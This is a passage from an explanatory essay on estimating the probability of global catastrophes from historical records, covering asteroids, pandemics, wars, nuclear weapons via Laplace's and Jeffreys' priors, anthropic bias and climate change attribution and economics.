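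Surveys have found more than 90% of the kilometre-sized asteroids near the Earth, but a much smaller share of those around 140 metres, so they reduce the estimated risk most for the impacts that would kill the most people. They do not reduce it for comets from the outer solar system, which spend nearly all their time too far away to see.

An impact with a true annual probability of 0.004 would still have a 67% chance of not happening in a given century. Beard and colleagues describe Gordon Woo's proposal to include near misses in the analysis, because very rare events are likely to be under-represented in the historical record. They also point out that no record, however long, could include an event that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

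### Pandemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues collected records of 476 epidemics from 1600 onwards for *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). They fitted their main curve to the 395 that occurred before the end of 1945, because modern vaccines and treatments changed the course of later ones. They had death tolls for 182 of those 395 epidemics. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people, and the remaining 105 had only dates.

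Marani and colleagues calculated an intensity for each epidemic by dividing the number of deaths per year by the world population. The intensities followed a curve with a power-law tail and an exponent of 0.71. The shape of this curve seemed stable over the centuries, but the number of epidemics a year varied ninefold. The researchers therefore kept the curve fixed and let the number of epidemics change from one 20-year block to the next.

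"Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics" estimated that an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu, which killed 5.7 people per thousand each year, happened about once in 91 years at the rates of its time. At present rates it would happen once in 400 years, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489. The estimate for an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 was once in 59 years, with a 95% interval of 55 to 64.

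These figures were wrong. In March 2023 the journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. Likelier's web page *What are the odds of dying in the next pandemic?* quotes its explanation that the computer code had added up two years' epidemics instead of one year's, which made the probabilities too high. Marani and colleagues had found that tripling the number of epidemics would roughly triple the chance of an extreme one, so halving the number should roughly halve the chance. On that basis, an epidemic like the Spanish flu would come about once in 800 years and one like COVID-19 about once in 120.

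Both figures are far outside the intervals that Marani and colleagues published. They calculated these intervals by randomly raising or lowering each recorded intensity by up to 50%, ten thousand times. This method accounts for inaccurate historical death tolls, but it cannot account for missing epidemics, a badly chosen curve or a mistake in the code. An interval such as "332 to 489 years" rarely covers every possible source of error, though readers may assume it does.

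Researchers also dispute the shape of the tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, studied 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, and concluded that the largest follow a power law. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found that a power law with an exponent of 0.34 fitted the 43 epidemics that killed more than about 33,000 people, while a log-normal curve fitted all 72. Corral also simulated epidemics from the log-normal curve and could not tell their statistics from those of the real ones.

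Within the range of the data, the choice of curve makes a modest difference. With Corral's fitted values, 3.4% of epidemics are at least as deadly as the Black Death under the power law, and 1.3% under the log-normal. The gap grows to a factor of six for epidemics that kill at least 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity today, where the shares are 1.9% and 0.3%. The data cover 72 epidemics, which are too few to choose between the curves.

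Gaps in the record add to the problem. In the data, Corral found about three epidemics per century between 500 and 750, only one (the Black Death) in the seven centuries before 1485, and one every two years after 2000. When Corral used only the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, the exponent hardly changed, at 0.33. That is somewhat reassuring, but Corral points out that the shorter list may be just as incomplete.

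An epidemic that killed 10% of humanity in two years would be about nine times as intense as the Spanish flu. Extending Marani and colleagues' curve to that intensity and halving the resulting rate gives roughly one such epidemic every 3,700 years, or a 2% chance of one by 2100. The calculation combines today's frequency of outbreaks with the deadliness of epidemics before 1945, so it leaves out the effects of most modern medicine. Other changes raise the risk. Marani and colleagues cite evidence that new diseases are emerging more often as people disturb animal habitats, and they warn that the rate of extreme epidemics could triple within decades.

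Simulation can account for such changes directly. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues modelled how viruses jump from animals to people and then spread in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023). According to *Global health 2050*, they used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible pandemics. They put the yearly chance of a death toll like that of COVID-19 at 2% to 3%, compared with a little under 1% from Marani and colleagues' method after the correction. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one concerns total deaths and the other deaths per year. The simulations also depend on assumptions about travel and government response that a plain count does not need.

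Respiratory pandemics cause an average of 2.5 million deaths a year in these simulations. This is the most useful result for a ranking because it is already an expected harm. Most years would have far fewer deaths, and a few would have tens of millions.

### Wars

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, argued in the mid-20th century that wars begin at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law. Clauset tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the timing fitted a Poisson process.

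The sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fitted a power law. Clauset gives an exponent of 1.53, plus or minus 0.07, for the probability of a war of a particular size. The other exponents here describe the probability of a war of at least a given size, and the equivalent figure for Clauset's data is 0.53, which means the tail is very heavy.

No war since 1945 has come near the Second World War in deaths, and many scholars call the decades since the "long peace". Clauset defines large wars as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

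Clauset simulated thousands of alternative histories to see whether luck could explain the difference. In each, wars started in the same years as the real ones, but their sizes were drawn at random from the real list. The probability of a calm stretch like the one after 1940, with no more than five large wars in 64 years, was 62%. The probability of a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939 was 11%. Both the world wars and the long peace could therefore have come from a process that never changed.

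The long peace would have to last about another hundred years before Clauset's test could distinguish it from chance. Even if no large wars had occurred after 2003, the required period would have been only a few decades shorter, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since ruled out that scenario.

But failing to detect a change is weak evidence that nothing has changed. With so few large wars, the test would miss a fairly large improvement, and Clauset claims only to have ruled out a dramatic one. People who believe war has declined can point to plausible causes, such as trade, alliances and the spread of democracy. Clauset accepts that these may have reduced the risk, but adds that they can reverse.

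The result also depends on counting deaths in absolute numbers. Other researchers divide by world population and find a decline. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it would make almost any steady series of wars look like a decline, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. This seems right as a point about what causes wars, but someone who defines a catastrophe as the death of a given share of humanity still has to divide by population. The Second World War's 16.6 million battle deaths were 0.7% of humanity in 1939 and would be 0.2% today.

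Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, with an error of about one percentage point. Extending the model to a war whose battle deaths equal 10% of humanity gives about a 5% chance by 2100, with a range of 4% to 7% if only the exponent is uncertain. That range is far too narrow, because such a war would be almost 50 times larger than the largest in the data. The calculation also includes only battle deaths, while most of the people who died in the Second World War were civilians.

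Nuclear weapons make the extrapolation even more doubtful. They could kill hundreds of millions of people within days, which no army in Clauset's data could do, and fear of them may also have prevented some wars. An analyst can therefore learn more from past wars about how often powerful states fight than about how many people would die if they used their nuclear weapons.

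## When the record contains no cases

Historians can count wars, but no nuclear weapon has been used in one since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, according to Morning Star's *This Hiroshima Day, we are closer than ever to nuclear war* (2026). The 81 years from 1946 to 2026 therefore contain no uses. Dividing zero by 81 gives an annual rate of zero, which is not a credible estimate of the risk.

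The quiet years still rule out high rates. If nuclear use had a 10% chance of happening every year, the chance of 81 years without it would be about 1 in 5,000. Statisticians turn this reasoning into an upper bound by finding the probability at which such a quiet record would be only 5% likely. The chance of no events in n years, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting that equal to 5% makes pn equal to the natural logarithm of 20, or almost exactly 3. So:

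95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

For 81 years, the approximation gives 3.7% and the exact formula gives 3.6%. If the annual risk were above 3.6%, the chance of seeing no cases in 81 years would have been less than 5%.

Every annual risk from zero to 3.6% fits the record reasonably well. The bound doesn't mean that the risk is about 3.6%, or that there is a 95% probability that it is lower. Over the 74 years to 2100, a steady 3.6% would imply a 94% chance of at least one use, and a risk of zero would imply no chance. A ranking needs a narrower range, which requires a prior.

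### From a bound to an estimate

In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before looking at the record. By Bayes' rule, after n quiet years each possible value of p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n. The weighted average of p is the chance of an event next year:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

For nuclear use in 2027, the estimate is 1/83, or 1.2%. Each further quiet year would lower the estimate a little, so after n quiet years the chance of t more is (n + 1)/(n + t + 1). With n = 81 and t = 74, this is 82/156, so the chance of at least one use by 2100 is 47%.

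The statistician Harold Jeffreys preferred a prior proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which puts more weight near 0 and 1. It gives consistent answers whether the analyst works with probabilities or odds. After n years without an event, the chance of one in the next year is 0.5/(n + 1), about half of Laplace's figure. Under this prior, the chance of nuclear use by 2100 falls to 28%.

The gap between 47% and 28% comes from the choice of prior, not from anything about nuclear weapons. Both priors also give a 50% chance of the event in the first year, which is hard to believe anyone thought at the outset. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule would have given even odds of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb. The essay recommends choosing a sensible first-year probability instead, perhaps based on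 how often all-out wars have begun between the two most powerful countries, and then updating it in the same way. It uses 2% as an illustration. The table adds a much lower starting point.

| Prior | Chance in the first year | Chance in 2027 | Chance of at least one use by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 1.2% | 47% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 0.6% | 28% |
| Starting at 2% | 2% | 0.8% | 36% |
| Starting at 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.09% | 6% |

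Someone who started at 0.1% has learned almost nothing from 81 years without a nuclear attack, because that is the record they expected.

Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on the unit of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. The paper proposes a rule that doesn't depend on the unit, in which the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, is 1/(1 + t/T). For nuclear use, this only raises the estimate from 47.4% to 47.7%, because the record was already divided finely, into 81 yearly trials.

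The starting date matters more. Adding 1945 to the record as a year with a nuclear attack raises Laplace's figure for 2100 from 47% to 72%. Sevilla and Erdil advise against counting an event that the analyst used as the start of the record, since such a record is bound to contain it. Another reason to start later is that in 1945 only one country had nuclear weapons, so its enemy could not retaliate with them.

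All these calculations assume that every year carries the same risk. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists four episodes that look much more dangerous than ordinary years: the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Russia's war on Ukraine in 2022 and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. If nearly all the risk came from episodes like these, the record would amount to four trials instead of 81. At the same 95% level, four crises without nuclear use are compatible with a chance of nuclear use of up to 53% per crisis.

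### One use is not a global catastrophe

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people, according to UN News' *Hiroshima fosters hope, 81 years on from nuclear catastrophe* (2026). A global catastrophe, as defined here, would have to kill more than 800 million. Getting from one to the other takes at least two more steps:

P(global catastrophe) = P(use) × P(large exchange, given use) × P(over 10% of humanity dies, given a large exchange)

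Suppose that one use in ten leads to a large exchange and that half of large exchanges kill more than a tenth of humanity. The 47% from Laplace's prior then becomes 2.4%, and the 28% from Jeffreys' prior becomes 1.4%. If half of all uses led to a large exchange, the figures would be 12% and 7%. I invented the chance of escalation, but it matters more here than the choice between the two priors.

 The record since 1945 contains no case of either later step.

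There is reason to expect some uses of nuclear weapons to stay limited. Bunn notes that a leader might attack a state that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, or might use a single weapon, believing the enemy would not dare to reply. Other facts suggest that a conflict could escalate. Evans (2026), in *The threat of nuclear weapons is greater than ever*, counts more than 12,200 warheads. About 2,000 American and Russian weapons are ready for launch at short notice, and each president would have four to eight minutes to decide whether to fire them. The death toll after a large exchange depends on smoke, harvests and food trade, which researchers have to model.

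The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 4% chance of a nuclear global catastrophe by 2100. Combined with Laplace's 47%, that figure implies that about one use in 12 would end in global catastrophe. With Jeffreys' 28%, the ratio is about one in seven. Neither ratio is absurd, so the absence of nuclear attacks can't show whether the forecasters were right.

### What human survival shows about natural risks

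The same reasoning gives much stronger results when the record is long. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years without dying out. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used that fact to set an upper bound on the total risk of extinction from natural causes, including undiscovered ones.

At a constant extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this formula to compare humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years at different rates. Survival would have been almost certain at 1 in 100 million a year, a tenth as likely at 1 in 87,000, and a millionth as likely at 1 in 14,000. They are therefore modestly confident that the rate is below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certain that it is below 1 in 14,000. The 3/n rule gives a bound between these, 1 in 67,000. Counting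 from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the modest-confidence bound to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century.

Other evidence is consistent with this. The fossil record suggests that a typical species in the human family lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across arrive about once in 6 million years, and the 18 known mass extinctions of the past 541 million years average one every 30 million years. Supervolcanoes are harder to reconcile, because one estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, far more often than the modest bound. But such eruptions need not threaten extinction, and human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the huge eruption 74,000 years ago.

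These bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, such as asteroids. They cover natural pandemics only in part, because air travel could spread a disease that would once have died out locally. They still help in judging estimates of pandemic risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if natural disease had a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing extinction, modern conditions must have multiplied the ancient risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound.

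Nuclear weapons, industrial warming and AI did not exist for most of those 200,000 years, and humanity's survival before they existed is not evidence that they are safe. For a technology with a four-year record and no disasters, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk of disaster is 53%. AI takeover may not have even a four-year record, because it requires systems capable of taking over. If no such system has existed yet, the absence of a takeover so far is not evidence of what one would do.

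Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, and they illustrate this with John F. Kennedy's opinion that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. That estimate multiplies Kennedy's guess by an assumed figure, whereas the bound on natural risk comes from fossils.

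### Histories that only survivors can read

Some researchers conclude that a record of survival is biased evidence about the risk of human extinction, because no human record could include an extinction. A survey of old soldiers would be biased evidence about the dangers of war in the same way.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives an example that is easiest to follow with a thousand imaginary planets. Each has a 50% chance of a vast volcanic eruption in a given period, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets escape an eruption, and intelligent life survives on about 50 of the others. Of these 550 planets, only one in 11 has an eruption in its past, so the true probability is 5.5 times as high as the survivors' records suggest. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence in historically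 based probability estimates".

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this effect could undermine their bound. They added a second random event to their model, the point at which a species becomes able to study its past. In the simplest version, this takes a single step that is equally likely in any year. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the 1 in 14,000 bound loosens only to about 1 in 12,000. If extinction rates were very high, the few species that lasted long enough to become observers would have done so unusually early, and would look back on a much shorter past than humans do.

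The bound fails only if becoming an observer takes close to 200,000 years, with almost no chance of happening sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing could evidently vary widely.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed, because survival is evidence that the danger is low. Suppose geologists find one eruption in 11 periods and want to know whether the chance per period is one in two or one in 11. Life had a 0.14% chance of lasting 11 periods at the higher rate and a 39% chance at the lower, which favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Given that life lasted, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate.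 Together, these results favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The geologists would have got the same answer by treating the eruptions like coin flips and ignoring survival.

According to Thomas, Ćirković and colleagues consider the second comparison and neglect the first. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history but whose existence never depended on it. The Martian can use the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, and a human who knows the same facts has no reason to conclude otherwise.

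The argument depends on a disputed choice about where reasoning should begin. Thomas starts with people who know who they are and match their beliefs to known chances, as they would for a coin. Some philosophers start instead with someone who doesn't yet know which person in history they are, and whose answer can depend on how many people would exist under each hypothesis. Thomas objects that this would make ordinary reasoning about a coin depend on how many people will exist if it lands heads. That is a good reason to prefer Thomas's simpler starting point, though it won't persuade everyone.

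The dispute has little effect on the risks in this ranking. Astronomers can count asteroids regardless of what has happened on Earth. Almost any use of nuclear weapons since 1945 would have left plenty of people to record it, so survivorship bias cannot explain why there are no such records.

### Near misses

A record with no disasters may still contain many near misses. Woo proposes including them, an approach Beard and colleagues describe as counterfactual analysis. Suppose, for example, that in a century 40 asteroids of some size passed within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre, and none hit. The Earth covers a hundredth of the area of a disc with that radius, so, ignoring gravity, about one pass in a hundred should be a hit. That gives an estimated 0.4 hits a century, or 0.004 a year, with a random error of about 16% from the count of 40. Without the near misses, a century with no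 hits would show only that the rate was probably below 0.03 a year.

The method works well for asteroids because researchers can use geometry to calculate the chance that a near miss would have been a hit. They have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a false alarm at a missile-warning station would have led to war. Spencer Graves proposed selecting a list of nuclear incidents, modelling the time between them, and then estimating subjectively how likely a repeat of each would be to end in war and how severe that war would be. A critic called the subjective step "rank speculation". Graves replied that refusing to speculate amounts in practice to treating the probability as negligible.

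Graves is right that leaving out the probability that an incident leads to nuclear use does not remove the need for one, but the estimated risk depends heavily on the value chosen. If each of 60 incidents had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of at least one use was 45%, and if each had a 0.1% chance, it was 6%. A history with no uses is unsurprising in either case, and it rules out only an average above about 5% per incident. A tenfold difference in the judged probability therefore produces an almost tenfold difference in the estimated annual risk.

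Outcomes provide some check on alarming guesses. Suppose someone thinks the chance of nuclear war in a crisis like Cuba is equally likely to be one in three or 1 in 100. One crisis that ends peacefully lowers their belief in the higher figure from 50% to 40%, and four in total lower it to 17%, which still leaves a substantial chance that Kennedy was right.

People also disagree about what a near miss shows. An officer who recognises a false alarm may have prevented a war by luck, or may be one of several safeguards that worked as intended. Assuming that every alarm came close to war makes the system look more fragile than it is. Secrecy makes it look safer, since governments have reasons to hide their worst mistakes. Several incidents during one crisis are not independent trials, because the same tension lies behind all of them. After a bad scare, officials may repair the fault that caused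 it. The incident is then evidence of how dangerous the old system was, but only weak evidence about the new one.

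## Climate change as a mix of observed and modelled risk

Climate change already kills people every year, so there is a historical record of its harm, but that record comes from a time when the planet was cooler. A count of past heatwaves gives a base rate for the climate in which they happened, and heatwaves become more frequent as the world warms.

An estimate of the expected harm from climate change has to combine three kinds of harm. The first has already happened, although researchers need models to work out how much of it warming caused. The second would follow from the 2 to 3°C of warming expected under present policies, a range that climate models cover fairly well. The third would come from extreme outcomes, such as a lasting collapse of world food production, which have no human precedent.

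### From emissions to warming

Researchers estimate greenhouse gas emissions mostly from records of fuel use, farming and land clearance. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for 2024 at 56.8 billion tonnes, give or take 5.5 billion, with every gas converted to the amount of carbon dioxide that has a similar warming effect. The margin of error is 8% either way for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, but 70% for carbon dioxide from land use. Governments' inventories for 2023 add up to 10.6 billion tonnes less than the researchers' total, mainly because governments subtract the carbon that managed forests absorb.

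The amount of carbon dioxide in the air is known much more precisely because instruments measure it directly. It averaged 425.6 parts per million in 2025, with an error of 0.4.

The warming so far is also well measured. According to WMO's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026), the first nine months of 2026 were about 1.47°C warmer than the pre-industrial average, and the past four years have been the four warmest on record. A single year's temperature also reflects natural swings such as El Niño, in which the Pacific releases stored heat. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity alone had caused 1.37°C of warming by 2025 and was adding 0.27°C a decade (range 0.2 to 0.4).

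Future emissions depend on what people decide to do. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges*, 2026). Even on the most ambitious path UNEP considers, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C, and Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that this path would require emissions cuts of 45% by 2035. Current pledges would deliver cuts of 11% to 15%.

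These projections can change quickly. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered its projection of warming under current policies to 2.8°C, from 3.1°C the year before, and a change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the fall. Projections that hold policy fixed may also overstate the risk. Beard and colleagues suspect that "business as usual" assumptions generally do, because they leave out new technology and better government, though they add that economic growth can make global systems more fragile.

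The response of the climate is uncertain too. Scientists summarise it as the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A doubling would cause about 1.2°C of warming if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds and ice change as well. If these feedbacks together return a fraction f of the warming as further warming, the sensitivity S is:

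S = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

The sensitivity is 3°C at f = 0.6. Lowering f to 0.5 reduces it by 0.6°C, but raising f to 0.7 adds 1°C and raising it to 0.8 adds 3°C. Symmetrical uncertainty about feedbacks therefore produces lopsided uncertainty about warming, with a long tail of high values.

From 1979 until 2021, the usual estimate of the likely range for long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C and a 90% range of 2 to 5°C. The IPCC combined several kinds of evidence, including the physics of clouds, the warming since the 19th century and the climates of the distant past. Some scientists still favour a higher value, including James Hansen and colleagues, who argued for about 4.5°C in 2025.

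The range of climate sensitivity matters even if carbon dioxide stays at its 2025 concentration indefinitely. Eventual warming from carbon dioxide is roughly S × log₂(C/278), where S is the sensitivity, C is the concentration in parts per million and 278 is the pre-industrial level. At the 2025 concentration, carbon dioxide alone would eventually warm the planet by 1.2°C if the sensitivity is 2°C, 1.8°C if it is 3°C and 3.1°C if it is 5°C.

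### How attribution works

*'전례 없는' '극단' '최악' '가중'…기후변화 대응 의지 있나* (정, 2026) reports that in 2026 heat, drought and wildfires in Europe led to more than 30,000 excess deaths, on a preliminary count, and that a flood after a glacier collapse in the Himalayas killed more than 1,300 people. These figures do not show how many of these people would have died in a cooler world, because estimating that requires a comparison with a climate that nobody has observed.

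In an event attribution study, researchers first define the event, for instance a three-day average temperature above some level in a particular region. They estimate its yearly probability in today's climate, p₁, from weather records and climate models. They then estimate its probability without human-caused warming, p₀, by running the models without the added greenhouse gases or by shifting the statistical curve back to pre-industrial temperatures. Two numbers summarise the result:

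probability ratio = p₁ / p₀

attributable fraction = 1 − p₀ / p₁

Suppose a heatwave now has a 10% chance of happening each year and would have had a 2% chance without warming. The probability ratio is 5 and the attributable fraction is 80%, so four out of five such heatwaves would not have reached that intensity in the cooler climate.

Warming did not necessarily cause 80% of the deaths, because a slightly milder heatwave might have struck anyway. If the real one killed 1,000 people and the same weather in a cooler world would have killed 600, warming caused 400 deaths, or 40%. Both percentages are correct, but an estimate of expected deaths should use only the 40%.

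Attribution is most reliable for heat, because temperature records are long and the physics is simple. It is less reliable for droughts and storms, and can be difficult even for heat if the event is extreme enough. After the 2021 heatwave in western Canada and the north-western United States, the research group World Weather Attribution estimated that such an event would happen about once in 1,000 years in the present climate and would have been at least 150 times rarer without warming. But the 1,000-year figure is very rough, because the temperatures were above the upper limit of a curve fitted to earlier years.

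### Deaths and economic losses

Few death certificates mention heat, so researchers have to estimate how many people it kills. They compare daily deaths with daily temperatures in places with good records, work out how much the death rate rises on hot days, and apply the result to the rest of the world. To find the deaths due to climate change, they repeat the calculation with the temperatures that would have occurred without it and take the difference.

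Lancet Countdown's *2026 Report* (2026), the work of 146 experts, provides the current global figures. Cockerill (2026), in *Heat Deaths Reach Record High*, reports its estimate that heat killed 540,800 people a year between 2016 and 2023, and that climate change caused 369,900 of those deaths, or 68%, up from 55% in the decade before. Heat killed 710,000 people in 2023, but would have killed about 200,000 without climate change.

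Warming also prevents some deaths from cold. Zhao and colleagues estimated in 2021 that cold contributed to about 4.6 million deaths a year worldwide and heat to about 490,000. Most deaths linked to cold happen on cool days rather than very cold ones, and it is unclear how many of them a warmer climate would prevent. An expected-harm calculation should still subtract the prevented deaths, which the heat figures above do not do. Those figures also leave out deaths from hunger, infectious disease and floods. The World Health Organization projected in 2014 that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, mostly from childhood undernutrition, malaria and diarrhoea. Its heat figure for 2030 was 38,000, a tenth of the Lancet Countdown's current estimate for the recent past. The older figure covered only elderly people and the two used different methods, but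 a gap that large shows how much the choice of method matters even for deaths already occurring.

For later decades, researchers also have to assume how well people will adapt. Carleton and colleagues (2022) projected deaths from heat and cold in 2100 under very high emissions. If people stayed as poor and as poorly adapted as they are now, climate change would cause 221 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people. Allowing for rising incomes and adaptation reduced this to 73. Masselot and colleagues (2025) studied 854 European cities and projected 2.3 million extra deaths by 2099 under high emissions and little adaptation, after subtracting the cold deaths that warming would prevent. Even with people's vulnerability to heat halved, they still projected a net increase in deaths.

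The amount of warming matters at least as much. Bressler (2021) projected 83 million extra deaths between 2020 and 2100 with 4.1°C of warming, and 9 million with 2.4°C. UNEP's estimate of warming under current policies is much closer to 2.4°C.

All of these projections fall well short of the 10% test for a global catastrophe. In a world of 10 billion people, Carleton and colleagues' 73 deaths per 100,000 would be 7.3 million deaths a year, or about 0.4% of humanity in five years. Warming would meet the test only if it had effects that these studies do not model, such as causing famine on several continents at once or helping to start a major war.

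Economic losses are harder to estimate than deaths. Cockerill reports that heat cost the world about $1.07 trillion in lost labour in 2025, a figure that depends on a model of how heat slows work. Long-range estimates vary greatly. Some economists add up the losses in each sector, while others compare economic growth in hot and cool years and project the relationship forward. In 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz used the second approach in *Nature* and projected that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within about 25 years. Critics then found that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, strongly affected the results. Leaving out Uzbekistan lowered the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. The journal retracted the paper in December 2025.

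### Weitzman's heavy tail and Nordhaus's reply

Most economic studies focus on the most likely amounts of warming. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this could be a serious mistake, because a small chance of ruin might outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The argument has two parts. The first is how much extra money is worth to people who have lost nearly everything. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to the inverse square of consumption, so an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost 90% of its consumption, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99%. The second is how quickly the probabilities fall. Both columns of invented probabilities below start at 1% but fall at different rates.

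| Consumption left | Value of an extra dollar | Chance with a heavy tail | Value × chance | Chance with a thin tail | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

The total settles near 1.1 with the thin tail, because each row adds less than the one before, but it grows without limit with the heavy tail, because each row adds ten times more than the last. A society that took this literally would give up almost anything today to secure a little more consumption in the worst future. Weitzman called the result a "dismal theorem".

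Weitzman also gave a reason to expect a heavy tail. Even if a quantity follows a bell curve, an analyst who estimates its width from a few observations should allow for the possibility that the curve is much wider than it looks. Averaging over the possible widths produces a heavy-tailed distribution. More data would thin the tail, but there can be no data on how societies cope with 8°C of warming. Weitzman averaged 22 studies of climate sensitivity and got a 5% chance of a value above 7°C and a 1% chance of one above 10°C.

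William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought the second condition was an implausible description of people's preferences, since people routinely accept small risks of death in exchange for modest benefits. The theorem's reasoning would also justify unlimited spending to reduce any other tiny chance of total ruin, such as a collision with a large asteroid.

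Nordhaus then tested the idea in the model and found that high climate sensitivity caused an economic catastrophe only if damage also rose very steeply with temperature and governments did nothing as the evidence came in. Weitzman answered that governments might learn too late, because the oceans warm slowly and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. He agreed that some limit must apply to the infinite result, but argued that the answer would then depend heavily on where an analyst set that limit.

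Nordhaus was right that the infinity comes from the mathematics and not from the climate. A ranking by expected deaths also cannot produce an infinite loss, because deaths are capped. But Weitzman's practical point still holds, since the two economists' damage estimates diverge widely only where there is no evidence. In the 2016 version of Nordhaus's model, 3°C of warming costs 2.1% of world output and 6°C costs 8.5%. Weitzman proposed an alternative in which 3°C costs 2.9% and 6°C costs 50%. Both 6°C figures are extrapolations, because no industrial economy has experienced that much warming. If there is a 5% chance of 6°C and a 95% chance of 3°C, the 6°C case contributes 18% of the expected loss on Nordhaus's figures and 48% on Weitzman's.

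Better evidence on climate sensitivity has weakened Weitzman's case somewhat. The IPCC's 2021 range implies about a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C, whereas Weitzman used a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C. Evidence on how societies would respond to extreme heat has not improved comparably.

### The call to study the worst cases

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They cited evidence that IPCC reports discussed warming of 3°C or more much less than its probability warranted, and asked whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction.

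"Climate Endgame" (2022) proposed research on four subjects: extreme warming over the long term, the ways warming could lead to mass death, the fragility of societies, and how to assess all of these together. Its main concerns included famine, extreme weather, war and disease, each of which could make the others worse. A country might survive a drought that raises food prices, but it would be less likely to if other countries also banned food exports and a war closed its ports. Studies that examine one kind of damage at a time will miss such combinations.

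Kemp and colleagues also estimated that by 2070 about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with about 30 million today. This figure assumes high emissions and rapid population growth.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in the same journal that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. They argued that climate research already focused too much on extreme scenarios, because thousands of studies had used emissions paths that no longer looked plausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were still plausible and neglected.

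The critics have a strong case on emissions, because many of the most alarming projections use RCP 8.5, a path in which the world burns far more coal than now seems likely. But moderate emissions could still cause severe warming if climate sensitivity turned out to be high. And a study that combines high emissions with an otherwise orderly world provides little evidence about whether societies would collapse. Research can therefore include too many high-emission scenarios and still too little work on social collapse.

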